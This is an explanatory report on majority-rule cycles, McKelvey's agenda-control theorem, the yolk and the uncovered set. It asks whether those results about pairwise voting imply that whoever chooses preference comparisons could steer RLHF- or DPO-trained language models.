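# Can training on pairwise majority preference steer an AI system anywhere?

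## Majority votes, policy spaces and training on comparisons

Social choice theory is the study of how the preferences of many people combine into one decision. One of its basic methods is the pairwise majority vote, in which voters compare two options and the one that more than half of them prefer wins. In 1785 the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet pointed out that even when every voter's preferences are consistent, a majority can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and another C to A. In the 1970s voting theorists found that when options differ in more than one respect, a chairperson who picks the right sequence of votes can usually lead a committee from any starting option to any other, including options that every member likes less than the starting one.

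Companies that build AI language models also collect pairwise preferences. People, and increasingly other AI models, pick the better of two responses to the same request, and developers train the model on large numbers of these choices. The voting results concern the same kind of data, pairwise choices from people who disagree, so whoever chooses the comparisons might be able to steer a model the way a chairperson steers a committee.

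### The majority relation

An option is anything that voters or raters can compare, such as a law, a tax rate or a model's answer to a question. One option beats another if more than half of the voters prefer it. The majority relation records which option wins in each pair, and an option that beats every other is a Condorcet winner. When a Condorcet winner exists, a chairperson who controls the order of votes has little power over the result, because once somebody proposes that option, no other can beat it.

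Condorcet discovered that there may be no option that a majority prefers to each of the others. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also uses, has three equal groups of voters. The first prefers x to y to z, the second y to z to x, and the third z to x to y. Two thirds of the voters then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, which is called a majority cycle. Each voter's preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, but the majority's preferences are not.

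### Why one dimension is orderly

The most important case without cycles is the familiar left-right line, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black worked out in 1948. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, sets out the framework that grew from Black's work. The options are points in a policy space, which is a line if they differ in one respect, a plane if they differ in two, and so on. Each voter has an ideal point, the option that voter likes best. On a line, preferences are single-peaked if a voter likes options less and less as they move away from the ideal point in either direction. With Euclidean preferences, a stricter version that applies in any number of dimensions, the voter prefers whichever of two options is closer to the ideal point.

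Suppose five committee members are choosing a tax rate, and their ideal rates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The median member wants 30. If someone proposes 36 instead, the members at 10, 20 and 30 all vote against it, since for them it is a move further in the wrong direction. If someone proposes 24, the members at 30, 40 and 50 vote against it. The same holds for any rival to 30, because the median member plus everyone on the far side always makes a majority. This is Black's median voter theorem: with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner. (With an even number there may instead be a short stretch of unbeaten points between the two middle voters.)

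The theorem identifies a winner, but majority preference also orders the rest of the line. With Euclidean preferences, a majority always sides with the median voter. For example, 24 beats 40 because the median member and the members at 10 and 20 are all below the halfway mark of 32. The majority ranking is therefore the same as the median voter's, so it cannot contain a cycle. Miller shows that single-peaked preferences are enough even without the Euclidean assumption. On a line, if x beats y, then everything that beats x also beats y. This rules out a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, because if z beats x, it must also beat y.

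None of this holds when the options are points in a plane. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's guarantee of a winner no longer applies once candidates differ in two or more respects. For example, suppose three voters with Euclidean preferences are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the starting option is the center, about 0.58 from each of them. The midpoint of any side is 0.5 from the two voters at its ends, so those two vote for it over the center. The center therefore loses to options in three different directions, each backed by a different pair of voters.

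An option's win set consists of all the options that beat it. On a line, the win set lies entirely to one side of the option. In a plane, it usually divides into regions that Miller calls petals, each pointing in a different direction and supported by a different majority. The political scientist Richard McKelvey used this geometry to prove in 1976 that, unless the ideal points have a rare symmetry, a chain of majority wins connects every point in the space to every other.

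Responses from a language model can differ in length, warmth, accuracy and caution at once. A single line probably doesn't represent them well, so Black's theorem doesn't guarantee in general that raters' majority preferences will be free of cycles.

### Four options and three voters

Condorcet's three-way cycle shows that majorities can go in a circle, but going around it does nobody in particular any harm. One more option changes that. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, use a legislature with four options, w, x, y and z, and note that three voters with these rankings produce the majorities they need:

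- Voter 1 ranks z first, then w, x and y.
- Voter 2 ranks x first, then y, z and w.
- Voter 3 ranks y first, then z, w and x.

Cross out w and what remains is exactly Condorcet's example. The new option sits directly below z in every ranking, like a slightly worse copy of it. With four options there are six possible contests:

| Contest | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
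| w against x | w | x | w | w wins 2–1 |
| x against y | x | x | y | x wins 2–1 |
| y against z | z | y | y | y wins 2–1 |
| z against w | z | z | z | z wins 3–0 |
| y against w | w | y | y | y wins 2–1 |
| z against x | z | x | z | z wins 2–1 |

Every option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. The win set is {y} for z, {x} for y, {w, z} for x, and {y, z} for w. The first four rows form a cycle through all four options: w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w.

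The fourth row is the only unanimous one, with all three voters preferring z to w. Pareto dominance requires just that at least one voter prefers an option and no voter prefers the other, so z Pareto-dominates w. Yet a committee that starts at z can reach w through three majority votes. Voters 2 and 3 replace z with y, voters 1 and 2 replace y with x, and voters 1 and 3 replace x with w. All three voters end up worse off, even though everyone votes honestly between the two options each time.

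These four options cannot be arranged on a line so that every voter's preferences are single-peaked. One of x, y and z would have to lie between the other two, and a single-peaked voter never ranks the middle option of three last. But of these three, voter 1 ranks y last, voter 2 ranks z last and voter 3 ranks x last, so none of them can be in the middle.

### How comparisons train a model

A language model generates text with some randomness, so the same request can lead to many different responses, each with its own probability. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, researchers call the rule that sets these probabilities a "policy." This report calls it a "model policy" to distinguish it from the policies that legislatures vote on. A model policy can put 60 percent probability on one response and 40 percent on another, whereas a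 committee that has to enact one law must choose a single option.

The classic way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a second model, the reward model, which scores each response. Finally, they adjust the first model to produce higher-scoring responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this recipe in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used roughly a million preference pairs.

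To collect a comparison, developers sample two or more responses to a prompt, often from the model in training or an earlier version of it, and a rater picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice as a draw from a population of raters, some share of whom would prefer the first response to the second. A preference matrix records this share for every pair of responses. In the four-option example, the entry for z over w is 1, and the entry for each of the other five wins is 2/3. The matrix holds more information than the majority relation, which counts both 51 percent and 99 percent as a win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems deliberately reduce the raters' choices to a single majority label for each pair, so some of this extra information never reaches the training.

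The reward model usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every response has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b depends only on the two scores:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If a scores one point higher, it is about 73 percent, and a lead of three points makes it about 95 percent. Only the difference counts, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. To fit the scores, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all the recorded choices:

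loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher. The reward model is normally a language model whose final layer outputs a number instead of text. This lets it score responses that no rater has seen.

Representing preferences with one score per response is a strong assumption, because no set of scores can put x above y, y above z and z above x. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a restriction of RLHF to transitive preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that standard practice assumes the Bradley-Terry model although real data may violate it. When the data contain a cycle, the fit still returns a score for each response, and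 those scores either order the responses or tie them.

In the last step, the developers change the model policy to raise the average score, but with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this step:

maximize: average score − β × KL(model policy, reference model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained to maximize the reward model's scores without a penalty ends up exploiting their errors. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

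If training can reach any model policy, this objective has an exact solution. Each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and two thirds of raters prefer the first, their Bradley-Terry scores differ by about 0.69. The trained model then gives the first response twice as often as the second when β = 1, and about a thousand times as often when β = 0.1. A small β can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the model, and the raters never see this setting.

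Other methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), inverts the exact solution above to express each response's score in terms of the model policy. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the recorded choices. It is simpler to run, but it still assumes that one number per response can account for the choices.

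Lambert describes preference training, which uses comparisons, as one of three components in how developers now shape a model. The others are learning from example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to check automatically. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that almost all modern pipelines include a preference training stage, with earlier models either writing the candidate responses or judging them.

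### Whether a path exists and whether training follows it

A path of majority wins is a sequence of options in which each one beats the one before. In the four-option example, there is a path from z to y to x to w. The path exists because of the three rankings, whether or not anyone holds a vote.

A group follows the path only under a particular procedure. Each vote is between a standing option and a challenger, and the winner becomes the new standing option. Somebody must also propose y, x and w in that order and then stop. If the votes end one round early, the outcome is x. If somebody proposes z again at the end, it defeats w unanimously.

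Fitting a reward model looks quite different, because all six contests can go into one dataset, in any order, and there is no standing option for a challenger to replace. Repeated training is closer to how a committee works. Developers sample new responses from the latest model, collect new comparisons and train again, so each round starts where the last one ended. But in the simulations in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), repeated training on cyclic preferences settled under some settings and kept oscillating under others.

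There are therefore two separate questions. The first is whether the preferences of the people or models making the comparisons contain a path of majority wins from one response to another. The second is whether a given training method moves the model policy along that path, if it exists.

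## How majority votes can lead from any point to any other

When options are points in a plane, a series of majority votes can almost always lead from any option to any other. McKelvey (1976) proved this for voters with Euclidean preferences in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. Miller gives a version of the proof that needs only school geometry, as do Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. This version is simplest with an odd number of voters who all have different ideal points.

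### Median lines and reflections

A median line is a straight line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. With five voters, at most two ideal points are on each side, so at least one is on the line. Every direction has exactly one median line. You can find it by sliding a line across the plane without turning it, counting the ideal points as it reaches them, and stopping at the middle one.

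The reflection of an option x through a median line M lies on the perpendicular from x to M, at the same distance on the other side. If x is not on M, every point strictly between x and its reflection beats x.

A voter with Euclidean preferences prefers any such point y to x if the voter's ideal point is on y's side of the line halfway between x and y. Since y is short of the reflection, this halfway line is closer to x than M is, so every voter whose ideal point is on or beyond M prefers y. These voters are a majority because fewer than half of the voters have ideal points on x's side of M, so y wins.

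At the reflection, the halfway line is M, and the voters on M are indifferent. Past the reflection, x wins. To move the outcome as far as possible in one vote, a chairperson should therefore propose a point just short of a reflection.

### When nothing beats a point

An option x is a Condorcet winner exactly when every median line passes through it. If even one median line misses x, a majority prefers some other option. If they all pass through x, then for any rival y, one of them is at right angles to the line from x to y. The voters on that median line, or on the side away from y, are a majority, and they all prefer x to y.

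In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out what this requires of the voters. One ideal point must be at x itself. The others must form pairs, with x on the straight line between the two members of each pair. Their distances from x don't matter. The pairs are needed because a line through x must remain a median line as it turns. Whenever it passes over an ideal point on one side of x, it must pass over another on the opposite side of x at the same moment, or there will be too many ideal points on one side of the line.

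For example, five voters at (0, 0), (0, 3), (0, −1), (2, 2) and (−4, −4) satisfy Plott's condition, and (0, 0) is a Condorcet winner. If the third voter moves slightly, from (0, −1) to (0.2, −1), the voters at (0, 3), (2, 2) and (0.2, −1) all prefer (0.1, 0.01) to (0, 0), and there is no longer a Condorcet winner. Saari (1997) makes the same point in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* with a drawing of five voters, one of whom shifts a little.

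Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, sums up the earlier results in terms of probability. If an odd number of voters have ideal points drawn at random from a continuous distribution over a plane, the probability that an unbeaten point exists is zero. In three or more dimensions, it is zero for even numbers of voters too. With an even number of voters in a plane, an unbeaten point can exist, and with four voters one always does. But Tovey proves that the probability falls quickly as voters are added, and with 22 voters it is already below 1 percent.

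Majority votes can lead from any point to any other even in very large populations, unless voters' preferences are perfectly balanced. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's condition for an unbeaten point to a continuous distribution of voters. In a plane, the condition requires that, for every wedge of directions from the unbeaten point, as many voters want to move into that wedge as into the opposite one. A symmetrical bell-shaped distribution meets this condition exactly, but a sample of an odd number of voters from it almost certainly won't.

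### From no winner to one enormous cycle

Suppose, then, that no point is on every median line. Take any two median lines. They cannot be parallel, because each direction has only one, so they cross somewhere. Some third median line must miss the crossing point, or that point would be a Condorcet winner. The three lines form a triangle. Let c be the center of the circle that just fits inside it, and s the circle's radius. (Feld and colleagues use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, because its size also limits how far one vote can move the outcome.)

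Take any option x, inside or outside the triangle. No point can be on the far side of all three lines, so x and c are on the same side of at least one of them. Reflect x through that line. Since c is on x's side of the line, the reflection is farther from c than x is. A point just short of the reflection is also farther from c than x is, and it beats x. So every option loses to another one farther from c.

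This is not quite enough, because ever smaller steps outward might never get past some fixed distance. But these steps don't fade away. If x is at distance t from the line, then

(reflection's distance from c)² = (x's distance from c)² + 4 × s × t

We can always choose a line for which t is at least s. If we count a distance as negative when x is beyond the line, the average of the three distances, weighted by the lengths of the triangle's sides, is exactly s, so at least one of them is s or more. Each vote can therefore add almost 4s² or more to the squared distance from c, and enough votes will take the outcome as far away as anyone likes.

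A chairperson can use this to get from x to any target y. The chairperson keeps moving outward until the latest winner is farther from every voter's ideal point than y is, then proposes y, which wins unanimously. The same method leads back from y to x, and the two paths together form a majority cycle that contains both. Since x and y can be any two points, a single cycle covers the whole plane.

Palfrey (2005), in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, describes McKelvey's own proof as a recipe that a clever agenda setter could use to manipulate a committee. The agenda setter is whoever decides which options voters compare and in what order.

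The result also means that a committee with no Condorcet winner can't narrow its choice in the plane by restricting itself to the top cycle, the smallest set of options each of which beats every option outside the set. This restriction can rule out many options when the list is short, but in the plane, as Miller notes, the top cycle contains every point.

### Three voters and three votes

Voter A is at (0, 2), voter B at (−1.73, −1) and voter C at (1.73, −1). They form an equilateral triangle around (0, 0), which is at distance 2 from each of them. Each side of the triangle is a median line, with two voters on it and the third to one side. The circle that touches all three sides has its center at (0, 0) and a radius of 1.

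Reflecting the starting option, (0, 0), through side BC gives (0, −2). Reflecting that point through side AC gives (3.46, 0), and reflecting once more through side AB gives (−3.46, 4). The squared distances from the center are 0, 4, 12 and 28, matching the formula for s = 1 and t = 1, 2 and 4. Each proposal in the table stops just short of a full reflection, so that two voters strictly prefer it to the previous option.

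| Option | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Vote against the previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | start |
| (0, −1.98) | 3.98 | 1.99 | 1.99 | wins 2–1 (B and C) |
| (3.43, 0) | 3.97 | 5.26 | 1.97 | wins 2–1 (A and C) |
| (−3.41, 3.95) | 3.93 | 5.23 | 7.14 | wins 2–1 (A and B) |

After three votes, the outcome is 3.93 from A, 5.23 from B and 7.14 from C. All three voters prefer the starting point, (0, 0), which is 2 from each of them, so if somebody proposes it again, it wins unanimously and completes the cycle. The four-option legislature has the same pattern of three majority wins in one direction and a unanimous vote back.

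The method depends on votes in which two voters gain a little and the third loses much more. The two supporters move between 0.01 and 0.04 closer to the outcome in each vote, while A loses 1.98 in the first vote, B loses 3.27 in the second and C loses 5.17 in the third. A majority vote counts only which option each voter prefers, so the size of these losses doesn't affect the result.

The distant option is also useful as a stepping stone. Suppose the chairperson's real goal is (3, −3). It would lose 3–0 to (0, 0), since it is more than 2 from everyone. But it beats the distant option, (−3.41, 3.95), by 2–1, because B and C are closer to (3, −3), at distances of 5.14 and 2.37.

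### Preferences that don't follow distance

Real preferences rarely match distances from an ideal point. A rater might mind a response that is too long much more than one that is too short, or care about length only when the answer is wrong. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that the theorem doesn't depend on Euclidean preferences. It needs only two conditions. Each voter must have a continuous utility function, so that a small change in an option makes only a small change in how much the voter likes it. And no two voters may rank all the options in any region, however small, the same way.

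The second condition helps explain why a line is so different. Two voters whose ideal points are both to the right of some stretch of the line agree about that stretch, since both want to go right. In a plane, two voters with different ideal points almost always want to go in slightly different directions, which lets the agenda setter split a majority and build a new one.

Under these conditions, a majority path generally connects almost any two points in a space of two or more dimensions. McKelvey shows that the cycle can stop short of the whole space only if preferences meet extremely restrictive conditions along the cycle's boundary. The reachable points include Pareto-dominated ones, like the last option in the three-voter example. The result also covers other voting rules, such as weighted voting without ties, as long as every division of the voters into two camps gives exactly one camp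 the power to decide.

### Paths without jumps

McKelvey's theorem is often confused with another from the same years. Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, studied paths on which the outcome moves continuously through the space and a majority supports each small movement. McKelvey's paths jump from one option to the next.

The first vote in the three-voter example shows how jumping differs from sliding. An outcome sliding down from (0, 0) gets closer to both B and C until it reaches (0, −1), on the line between them, where it is 1.73 from each. Moving further down would take it away from all three voters, so it stops there. The jump to (0, −1.98) succeeds because B and C compare that point only with (0, 0), not with the points in between. Miller observes that crossing median lines in this way is essential to McKelvey's result. In two dimensions, continuous paths stay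 more or less within the set of options that no other option Pareto-dominates, which in this example is the triangle.

Continuous majority paths can connect more of the space when it has more dimensions. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) puts the critical number of dimensions at two for an odd number of voters and three for an even number. At or above that number, there is almost never an unbeaten point. With one dimension above the critical number, the space may still divide into a finite number of regions, with majority paths connecting any two points in the same region. With two or more above it, majority paths connect any two points in the space. By these figures, an odd number of voters needs four dimensions before continuous paths are guaranteed to connect the whole space, whereas McKelvey's jumps need only two.

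*Structural instability of the core* (1986) extended these critical dimensions to rules that require a larger majority. Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that Schofield and McKelvey's proofs were incorrect and worked out which dimensions their approach supports. Saari then found the exact dimensions in which an unbeaten point can survive small changes in preferences. For simple majority rule, his results agree with Schofield's. Such a point can survive only on a line if the number of voters is odd, and in at most two dimensions if it is even. The results differ for some supermajority rules. When a proposal needs 30 of 35 votes, for example, such points can exist in up to 26 dimensions, one more than the earlier formula allowed. These corrections do not affect McKelvey's theorem for the plane, which rests on the reflection argument.

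AI training resembles both kinds of path. Training usually changes a model's policy gradually, by adjusting the probabilities of different responses. But in each comparison the rater sees only two complete responses, which can be as far apart as (0, 0) and (0, −1.98), and none in between.

### What the theorem assumes

Feld and colleagues list the assumptions behind the agenda setter's power and note that McKelvey recognized most of them in 1976. Voters must be sincere, meaning that they pick whichever of the two options they prefer, even if they could work out where the sequence is heading. (Voters who look ahead can do much better for themselves.) The setter must also be free to choose the order of the votes, hold as many as necessary, and propose options far from the current one.

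Voters must also notice tiny differences. In the three-voter example, anyone who ignored improvements smaller than 0.05 would have voted against all three proposals. The setter could still try less extreme proposals, but no move from the center gives two voters more than 0.27 each, which they get at the midpoint of a side. If voters ignore gains of that size, no proposal can beat the center. Tovey proves that if voters come from a distribution with a clear center and each requires some minimum improvement before giving up the current option, the probability that an unbeaten option exists approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, however small the minimum is. A rule against proposals that barely differ from the current option has a similar effect, as Feld and Grofman also find in *Stability induced by no quibbling*.

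The setter needs to know everyone's preferences fairly precisely. If the chairperson in the example had proposed (0, −2.02) instead of (0, −1.98), the proposal would have been just past the reflection and would have lost 3–0 instead of winning 2–1. The setter can leave a wider margin for error, but then each vote moves the outcome less.

The space must be continuous, so that there is always an option just short of a reflection. Tovey shows that restricting proposals to a discrete set, such as amounts in whole cents, can also restore stability in large populations with a clear center. A language model's possible responses also form a discrete set, though an enormous one, and a comparison dataset contains only the few that somebody sampled.

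Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a path exists, not that a committee or any other process will follow it. At (−3.41, 3.95), for example, the options that would win the next vote include (0, 0) and others still farther out, and the theorem does not determine which of them anyone will propose. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, warned political scientists against reading the result as a forecast. They argued that the lack of an equilibrium is a property of a model, and that it remains to be shown that actual votes behave that way. They cited laboratory experiments, published by Fiorina and Charles Plott in 1978, in which committees had every opportunity to cycle but the theorem did not seem to describe what they did. McKelvey later reached a similar view of elections and committees.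 His *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) shows that three very different ways of organizing majority rule, including competition between two candidates in a large electorate, all lead to outcomes in the same restricted part of the space.

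## How far votes can move the outcome, and which outcomes survive

McKelvey's theorem puts no limit on the number of votes a path may need. A chairperson could practically steer voters to an extreme outcome if it took three votes, but not if it took three hundred. The number needed depends mostly on how close the voters come to having a Condorcet winner.

### The yolk

Without a Condorcet winner, the median lines don't all meet at one point, but they usually still pass through a small region near the middle of the voters. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its center, c, is a kind of median position for the whole group. Its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having a Condorcet winner, and if r is zero, they have one. In three dimensions, the yolk is the smallest ball that touches every median plane. The economist Gordon Tullock anticipated the idea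 in 1967, and John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel made it precise in 1984. In the three-voter example, the yolk is the circle of radius 1 around (0, 0).

The yolk's radius, r, can also be understood as a margin of error. *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) describes a planner who knows each voter's ideal point only to within some margin. The planner replaces one option with another only if the same majority would prefer the new one wherever their ideal points lie within that margin. As the margin grows, fewer replacements pass this test. The smallest margin at which some option is safe from every rival is r, and the safe option is the center of the yolk. So when the yolk is small, even slight uncertainty about what voters want leaves the planner with an option that no rival clearly beats.

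### The limit on a single vote

Suppose y beats x. Let d be the distance from c to x, D the distance from c to y, and L the length of the jump from x to y. Measure positions along the direction of the jump, starting from c, so that x is at position a and y is at a + L. The median line at right angles to the jump touches the yolk, so its position is at most r. Since y can't be past the reflection of x through that line, the halfway point of the jump, a + L/2, is no farther along than the line is. So a + L/2 is also at most r. The jump changes nothing at right angles to its own direction, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

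D² − d² = (a + L)² − a² = 2L × (a + L/2) ≤ 2rL

The jump can't be longer than the detour from x to y through c, which has length d + D. Putting d + D in place of L and dividing both sides by it leaves

D − d ≤ 2r

A single vote therefore moves the outcome at most 2r farther from the center, and k votes move it at most 2kr. Feld and colleagues, and Miller, derive the same bound in a slightly different way.

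In the three-voter example, the yolk's radius r is 1. The outcome started at the center, and its distance from there was 1.98 after the first vote, 3.43 after the second and 5.22 after the third. The upper bound after three votes is 6, so the chairperson moved the outcome nearly as far as the bound allows. If r were 0.1, reaching a distance of 5.22 would take at least 27 votes.

Conversely, any option more than 2r closer to the center than x must beat x. If r = 1, an option at distance 10 from the center loses to every option closer than 8 and to none farther than 12.

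### Why outward paths zigzag

To move nearly 2r farther from the center in one vote, the outcome must jump across the center and land almost directly opposite where it started. The length of the jump is then close to the sum of the old and new distances from the center. With r = 1, getting from distance 10 to nearly 12 takes a jump of about 22, and getting from there to nearly 14 takes one of about 26. An agenda that moves outward as fast as possible therefore swings between opposite sides of the center, and the swings keep growing.

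A chairperson can't avoid this by pushing steadily in one direction. Once x is outside the yolk, it beats every option in a wide cone that starts at x and opens directly away from the center. Feld and colleagues call this the dominated cone. At distance 2r from the center, an option can beat x only if its direction from x is within 120 degrees of the direction to the center. The limit is about 96 degrees at 10r and about 92 at 30r, so a successful move from far out must go inward or almost sideways.

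Moving inward is much easier. One vote can move the outcome from any option outside the yolk to one inside it, and from any option more than 2r from the center to the center itself. Feld and colleagues also show that, however small the yolk is, a chairperson needs at most two votes to reach any option closer to the center than the current one.

This asymmetry matters most when nobody is steering. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel found that when proposals are random, outcomes concentrate within 4r of the center. A path to a distant option still exists, but random proposals are unlikely to follow it for long.

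### When each proposal must stay close to the last

Many groups don't consider proposals that differ greatly from the current option. The inequality D² − d² ≤ 2rL shows what such a limit does. If no jump can be longer than L, each vote adds at most 2rL to the squared distance from the center. The farther out the outcome already is, the smaller the gain in actual distance. Feld and colleagues worked out an example in which r is 1 and no jump can be longer than 6:

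| Distance from the center before the vote | Greatest distance after it | Gain | Share of the 2r limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 15 | 15.40 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 | 10% |

At distance 2 the cap makes no difference, because the largest possible gain needs a jump of only 6. At distance 30 it removes nine tenths of the possible gain. With the cap, each vote adds at most 12 to the squared distance, so moving from the center to distance 30 takes at least 75 votes, compared with at least 15 without the cap. Returning to the center takes five votes, each moving the outcome by 6. Feld and colleagues suspected that in two dimensions a cap would eventually stop outward movement, but they did not try to prove it.

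Something similar may happen in AI training, where the two responses in a comparison often come from the same model. If they are much alike, each comparison covers only a short distance. The figures in the table don't carry over directly, because they depend on the assumption that preferences are Euclidean, and applying them to responses would first require choosing a way to measure the distance between two pieces of text.

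### How large the yolk is

These limits are all multiples of r, so they restrict a chairperson only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of the voters. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988) proved in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting* that r is at most half the radius of any circle that contains all the ideal points. Three of the median lines that touch the yolk form a triangle around it. Each line has a majority of voters on or beyond it, and any two majorities share at least one member, so at least one ideal point lies at or beyond each corner. The triangle therefore fits inside any circle that contains all the voters, and a circle inside a triangle has at most half the radius of any circle that contains the triangle.

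The three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle are the worst case, with a yolk of radius 1 inside a circle of radius 2. Most groups are well below this limit. The same paper shows that fewer than a quarter of the ideal points can be inside the yolk, and that adding two voters never enlarges the yolk if the line between them passes through it. This requirement is looser than Plott's condition, in which the line between each pair had to pass through a single point.

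Larger groups often have smaller yolks. In *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, Tovey (1990) proved that as the number of voters grows, the yolk's radius shrinks to zero with probability 1, in any number of dimensions. The proof assumes that voters' ideal points are drawn at random from a "strictly centered" distribution, which has a central point such that any line missing it has less than half of the population on the far side. Normal distributions qualify, as do uniform distributions over a square or a ball. For a square with sides of length 1, the proof also gives a rough bound on how quickly the yolk shrinks. The bound is too loose to be useful for 100 voters, but with 600 the probability that the radius exceeds 0.2 is below 0.000064.

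Computer simulations suggest that the yolk shrinks much faster than this. Miller reports that, beyond about a dozen voters, its average radius is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the voters halves it. With 435 randomly placed voters (the size of the US House of Representatives), the win set of an option some way from the center is almost a perfect circle, as it would be if a Condorcet winner existed.

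But these results depend on the voters having a common center. Tovey proved that for almost any distribution in two or more dimensions, the yolk shrinks to zero only if the distribution is strictly centered. If a third of the voters sit at each corner of an equilateral triangle, at distance 1 from the middle, the yolk's radius stays close to one half however many voters there are. If raters fell into three such camps, perhaps wanting brief, detailed and cautious answers, hiring more raters from the same camps wouldn't make the majority relation more orderly.

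Two clusters of voters can also produce a large yolk. Miller describes 435 voters, 218 in a left cluster and 217 in a right one, much like the modern House. Most median lines pass through a small area halfway between the clusters. But the left cluster is a majority by itself, so the vertical median line must touch that cluster's inner edge instead of running through the gap. The yolk must reach from there to the other median lines, which makes it large and pulls it toward the left cluster. If one voter moved from left to right, the yolk would shift toward the right cluster.

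Whether the yolk is small therefore depends on the particular group of voters, and somebody has to measure it. Tovey thought it too optimistic to conclude that instability is not a practical problem. Small committees make many real decisions, and data on the US Congress in the 1960s suggested a triangular pattern instead of a centered one. One common shortcut can underestimate the yolk's radius because it considers only the median lines that pass through two or more ideal points. Hu and Bailey (2024), in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, proved that, for an odd number of voters in a plane, the true radius is at most twice the shortcut's answer.

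### Covering

The yolk limits how quickly votes can move the outcome, but it doesn't identify which options a group should or will choose. The top cycle doesn't either. A single majority cycle covers the whole plane, so no smaller set beats everything outside it. In the four-option legislature, the top cycle also contains every option, including w, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

Miller proposed a stricter test in 1980. One option covers another if it beats it and also beats everything the other one beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that nothing covers. For the four-option legislature, the results are:

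| Option | Beats | Loses to | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | x | y and z | z |
| x | y | w and z | nothing |
| y | w and z | x | nothing |
| z | w and x | y | nothing |

Option w beats only x. Since z beats both w and x, z covers w. Option y also beats w but loses to x, so it does not cover w. The uncovered set is {x, y, z}, the three options in Condorcet's original cycle.

The test excludes w because every voter prefers z to w. Any voter who prefers w to a third option must also prefer z to that option, since each voter's preferences are transitive. So z can beat every option that w can beat, with at least as many votes. The same reasoning applies to any option that every voter ranks below some other option, so the uncovered set never contains such an option.

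With a finite list and no ties, at least one option is always uncovered. An option that covers another beats that option and everything that option beats, so it has more wins. Nothing can therefore cover an option with the most wins.

An uncovered option also either beats any given rival directly or beats something that beats the rival, which Miller calls the two-step property. Suppose x is uncovered and does not beat y. With no ties, y beats x. Since y does not cover x, x must beat some option z that y does not beat, and with no ties, z beats y.

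A committee can therefore get from any starting option to any uncovered one in at most two votes. Reaching a covered option can take more votes. Going from z to w took three, and no shorter path exists because w beats only x and x does not beat z.

### What a majority record reveals about unanimity

A covered option is not always Pareto-dominated. Suppose two voters join the four-option legislature, one who ranks the options w, x, y, z and one who ranks them in the opposite order. Their votes cancel out in every contest, so the majority relation stays the same. But w is now one voter's first choice, so no other option Pareto-dominates it. It is therefore impossible to tell from the majority relation alone whether w is Pareto-dominated.

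*A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein, 2015) proves that an observer who knows only which option wins each pairwise contest can be certain that an option is not Pareto-dominated exactly when it is uncovered. For any majority relation, there is some group of voters who would produce it and for whom every covered option is Pareto-dominated.

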